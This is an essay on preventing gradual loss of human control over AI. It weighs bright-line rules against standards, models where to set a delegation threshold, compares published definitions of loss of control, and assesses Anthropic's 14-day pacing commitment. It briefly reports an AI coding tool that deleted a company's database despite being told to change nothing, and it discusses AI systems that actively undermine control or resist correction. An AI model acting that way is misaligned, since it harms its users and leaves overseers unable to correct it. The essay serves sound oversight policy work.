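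Some delegations carry the same small risk at every step, as smoking would if each cigarette had a small, independent chance of causing cancer. The hundredth cigarette would be the same bet as the first, so a smoker who was right to take the first seems right to take them all. Suppose each new AI system that a government connects to its power grid has a 1% chance of causing a failure that nobody can repair. After 100 systems, the chance of at least one such failure is about 63%. A government that planned to stop when the next step looked too risky would never stop, because the risk of each step stays at 1%.

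### Why the law uses arbitrary numbers

Legislators set exact age and speed limits, even though nobody becomes more mature at midnight on their eighteenth birthday and driving at 31 miles an hour is hardly more dangerous than driving at 30. They do so because people have to know what the law allows before they act, and because arguing about each case would bring back the puzzle of the heap.

From the end of 1995, Montana had no numerical daytime speed limit for cars and required only that drivers keep to a "reasonable and prudent" speed. In 1998 the state's supreme court struck the law down because drivers couldn't tell how fast was too fast, and the next year the legislature set a limit of 75 miles an hour.

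A precise rule, or bright line, is worked out before people act, while a standard such as "reasonable" is mostly worked out afterwards, when a judge applies it. Louis Kaplow's *Rules versus Standards* (1992) draws this distinction and argues that rules usually cost more to write and standards cost more to apply, so rules are better for situations that come up often. Suppose a government spends $2 million working out exactly which decisions a person must review, and can then inspect each office for $100. A general duty of "adequate human oversight" costs $200,000 to write, but each inspection costs $5,000 because the inspector has to settle what "adequate" means in that office. If each office is inspected once, the precise rule is cheaper when it covers more than about 367 offices.

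A standard is better suited to a handover that happens once, such as giving an AI system control of a country's air defences. Even in common cases, a rule will give the wrong result for some people, such as a sensible driver of 17. But using a standard to avoid those mistakes lets every office argue that its own next step is still adequate.

Rivals with no police or court above them need a line that both will keep to voluntarily. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that such a line holds better when it is conspicuous. He asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if the two couldn't communicate. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. They chose what they expected the other person to expect. Schelling thought "no gas" worked as a limit in war for the same reason. Once an army uses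 some poison gas, neither side has an obvious place to stop.

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. That line stands out because it gives AI no share of the decision, whereas a limit of 30% would invite the other side to ask why it shouldn't be 35%. The line still isn't completely sharp, because a president with six minutes to decide might accept whatever a computer recommends.

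### Where to put the line

A line can be arbitrary and still be in a better or worse place. Suppose an organisation loses control once machines make a certain share of its decisions without review. Nobody knows the share, but it is equally likely to be anywhere from 40% to 80%. If the organisation stops early, it gives up 1 unit of savings for every percentage point it could still have delegated safely. If it stops too late, it loses *K* units. With the line at *L* percent, where *L* is between 40 and 80, the average cost is

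(80 − *L*)² / 80 + *K*(*L* − 40) / 40.

Moving the line up by one point saves 1 unit if control would survive that point, which has a probability of about (80 − *L*)/40. It loses *K* units if control ends within that point, which has a probability of 1/40. The expected saving equals the expected loss when *L* is 80 − *K*. The best line is never below 40, because delegation up to 40 is safe in this example.

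| Loss from stopping too late (*K*) | Best line | Chance of losing control | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70% | 75% | 8.75 |
| 30 | 50% | 25% | 18.75 |
| 40 | 40% | 0% | 20 |
| 400 | 40% | 0% | 20 |

If little is at stake, the organisation should accept a high chance of losing control. But once *K* reaches 40, the best line is at the start of the borderline zone, and it stays there however much worse the loss becomes. A *K* of 40, which isn't especially large, means that losing control is as bad as giving up the savings on 40% of the organisation's decisions. Anyone who thinks it is worse than that can place the line without settling how much worse it is or where in the zone control ends.

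The calculation assumes that control ends at an exact but unknown point, as epistemicists believe. Suppose instead that control fades evenly, so that the loss grows from 0 at 40% to *K* at 80%. Each percentage point of delegation in that range then saves 1 unit and adds *K*/40 to the loss. The organisation should again stop at 40% if *K* is more than 40, so for large losses the advice doesn't depend on which theory of vagueness is right.

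The model treats all decisions as equally important and assumes that everyone knows the zone starts at 40%. If the real start could be lower, a large *K* is a reason to stop lower too. The model also doesn't let the organisation learn as it hands over more decisions, although a real one could begin at 40% and go further if its checks gave good results. If the organisation could take decisions back easily, *K* would be smaller and it could set a higher line. The model also ignores competition, and a firm that stops at 40% may lose its customers to one that doesn't.

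The model also assumes that people stop at the line. Suppose *K* is 100 and an organisation that draws its line at 40% stops at 50% because of delays and exceptions. Its average cost rises from 20 to 36.25. It would have done better to draw the line at 30%.

### Lines proposed for AI

The best-known definitions of losing control of AI differ on how severe the loss must be. The International AI Safety Report, an expert review backed by some 30 governments, counts only cases where AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The EU's code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI covers the risk that people lose "the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

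Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety group Apollo Research, compared the two using a real incident in which an AI coding tool deleted a company's database after someone told it to change nothing. The incident arguably fits the EU's wording, since the tool's users couldn't reliably direct it, but it doesn't fit the International AI Safety Report's, because they could easily regain control.

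"No clear path" describes a point of no return, so people could be sure it applied only when it was too late. It is also unclear who would decide whether it applied. In a slow loss of control, somebody could nearly always describe a path back, such as a vote in parliament to switch the systems off, even if the country could no longer feed itself without them. The EU's wording is easier to use in time, because developers who sign the code have to assess the risk themselves. But it concerns one model at a time, and a government might be able to shut down any single model and still be unable to manage if it shut them all down.

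Stix and colleagues proposed three degrees of loss of control instead of a single definition. They rank events by severity (how many people an event affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm).

1. A deviation causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain.
2. Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain.
3. Strict loss of control is as severe as possible and permanent, as with human extinction.

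Stix and colleagues looked through 130 works and found 40 scenarios of loss of control, of which only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the damage in dollars. They set the upper limit of a deviation at about $1.4 billion, a 2011 American government threshold for a cyberattack of national importance, adjusted for inflation. By that measure, Knight Capital's loss of $460 million would have counted as a deviation if an AI system had caused it. They stress that their boundaries are not exact. They also used the same dollar estimate for severity and persistence, so in practice the two scales measure the same thing.

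An emergency agency could apply the dollar threshold fairly quickly after an accident. The threshold would be useless for a slow loss of control that makes a country richer, because there would be no damage to add up. Stix and colleagues left human disempowerment out of their study because it was too uncertain. Their advice to give an AI system only the permissions its task requires is more helpful here, because an operator can check a list of permissions before switching the system on. Each extra permission may be necessary for some task, though, so an organisation would also need to limit the total.

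Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, explain that the International AI Safety Report also separates passive loss of control from the active kind, in which an AI system undermines human control. This distinction affects what people look for, though it doesn't determine when they should stop. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies and judged loss of control "weakly plausible". They considered only the active kind, because a system that resists correction is harder to recover from, so their verdict doesn't cover whether people are giving up oversight on their own.

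Barrett and colleagues borrow a method from safety engineering that comes closer to providing a line. Engineers write down the limits a system must operate within, and count control as lost when the system goes outside them. A hospital could do this for a program that sorts patients by urgency. The method is harder to apply to a whole economy, and Barrett and colleagues' analysis doesn't cover systems with no single controller.

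Passive loss is best tracked by measuring what people do. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) found that as AI agents prove useful, their operators check the results less critically, lose track of what the agents have done and hand over authority they never meant to give. The paper draws on 14 interviews with experts, and nobody has tested its methods on a confirmed case. It suggests looking for this drift in procurement records, budgets and regulatory filings. An auditor could do that while the change was under way, but somebody would still have to decide how much drift is too much.

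### Fourteen days

Companies already use AI to help build better AI, from filtering data to writing code. At the far end of this range, a model would build its successor without human involvement, and that successor would build the next. To prevent this, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a "speed limit" that would legally require companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. In the meantime, Anthropic will wait 14 days, as an experiment.

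Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the offer hopelessly inadequate. He calculates that if AI is six generations away from escaping human control, waiting 14 days at each one gains only 84 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, is more favourable. His group, the AI Futures Project, estimates that a 14-day wait, kept up throughout, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. For a wait of 60 to 90 days, the estimated delays are about two months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively. These are all medians with wide uncertainty. Lifland also sees value in practising the technique, which seems right, since a company that has never waited 14 days is unlikely to manage 90.

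Anthropic can easily count 14 days, but it is harder to decide which models must wait. The commitment covers models that advance "the frontier of capabilities", and the proposed law would cover those with "significantly greater" capabilities. Suppose "significantly" meant 10% better on some test. A company could then build nine models in a row, each 9% better than the last, and more than double its score without having to wait. Regulators could close this gap by comparing each new model with the last one that did wait. Lifland's estimates for 60 to 90 days generously assume that the wait applies to every small improvement.

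Even a perfect waiting period would address only one kind of gradual loss of control. It would delay AI research done by AI, but it wouldn't affect a ministry that automates one decision after another with a two-year-old model.

### Devices from the history

Each of the older devices for keeping control has its own weakness against gradual change.

| Device | Example | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
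| Dated act | The Dutch student grants law of 1986 | Officials had stopped judging cases years before |
| Automatic trigger | The trading halt after a 7% fall in share prices | It ignores a slower fall |
| Override clause | The British Treasury's power to direct the Bank of England | Nobody has used it, so nobody knows what using it would cost |
| Judicial standard | The "determining role" test for credit scores | It applies only after somebody has gone to court |
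| Expiry date | The First Bank of the United States' charter, which ran out in 1811 | Lawmakers may renew it without thinking, or let something useful lapse |

The trading halt compares prices with the previous day's close. If the market fell by 2% a day for 20 days, it would lose a third of its value without triggering a halt. That is reasonable for a rule meant to stop panics. A trigger meant to catch slow losses has to compare the present with a fixed starting point, such as the year an agency first used AI.

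Expiry dates suit slow change best because they force people to review the whole series of steps. A legislature that renews an agency's use of AI every five years can ask whether it would approve all of the current use if it were starting from scratch. An expiry date also reverses the ratchet that Gorsuch described, in which the President's veto protects a delegation from repeal. If the delegation expires automatically, a majority in either chamber can end it by refusing to renew it.

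However, renewal can become a habit. Congress put expiry dates on 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. An expiry date is also ineffective if nobody can do the work any other way. A tax office whose AI licence expires needs staff who can assess tax returns without it.

### Lines that move when they bind

The obvious objection to an arbitrary line is that people will move it as soon as it stops them from doing something they want. US law limits the national debt to an exact dollar figure, but Congress has raised, extended or redefined that limit nearly 80 times since 1960. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause automatically if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 it replaced that promise with one that applies only if the company judges that it is leading the AI race and that the risk is material. The 14-day wait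 is already far shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to commercial pressure, though Amodei says the company may lengthen the wait over time.

This is a good objection to lines that people draw for themselves. Congress both borrows the money and sets the limit, whereas drivers can't change the speed limit on the road they are using. Since 1971, no American state has been able to raise its voting age above 18, because that would take a constitutional amendment. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, made a similar point to Fortune (2026) in September about Anthropic's earlier slowdowns. He asked for "predictable, verifiable pacing" across all the leading companies instead of ad hoc decisions.

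Even a line that moves has some use, because people can see when it moves. Anthropic's change of policy in February drew criticism, while a company that had never made the promise could have drifted just as far without anyone noticing. Lawmakers can also make a line harder to move by delaying the effect of any change. Under the Twenty-seventh Amendment, a pay rise that members of Congress vote themselves doesn't take effect until after the next election.

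The same could work for AI. If a company could shorten its waiting period only with an outside body's consent and a year's notice, it would gain nothing by asking in the week a new model was ready. The law Amodei proposes would let an agency lengthen the wait. Until such a law exists, Anthropic can end its 14-day experiment at any time.
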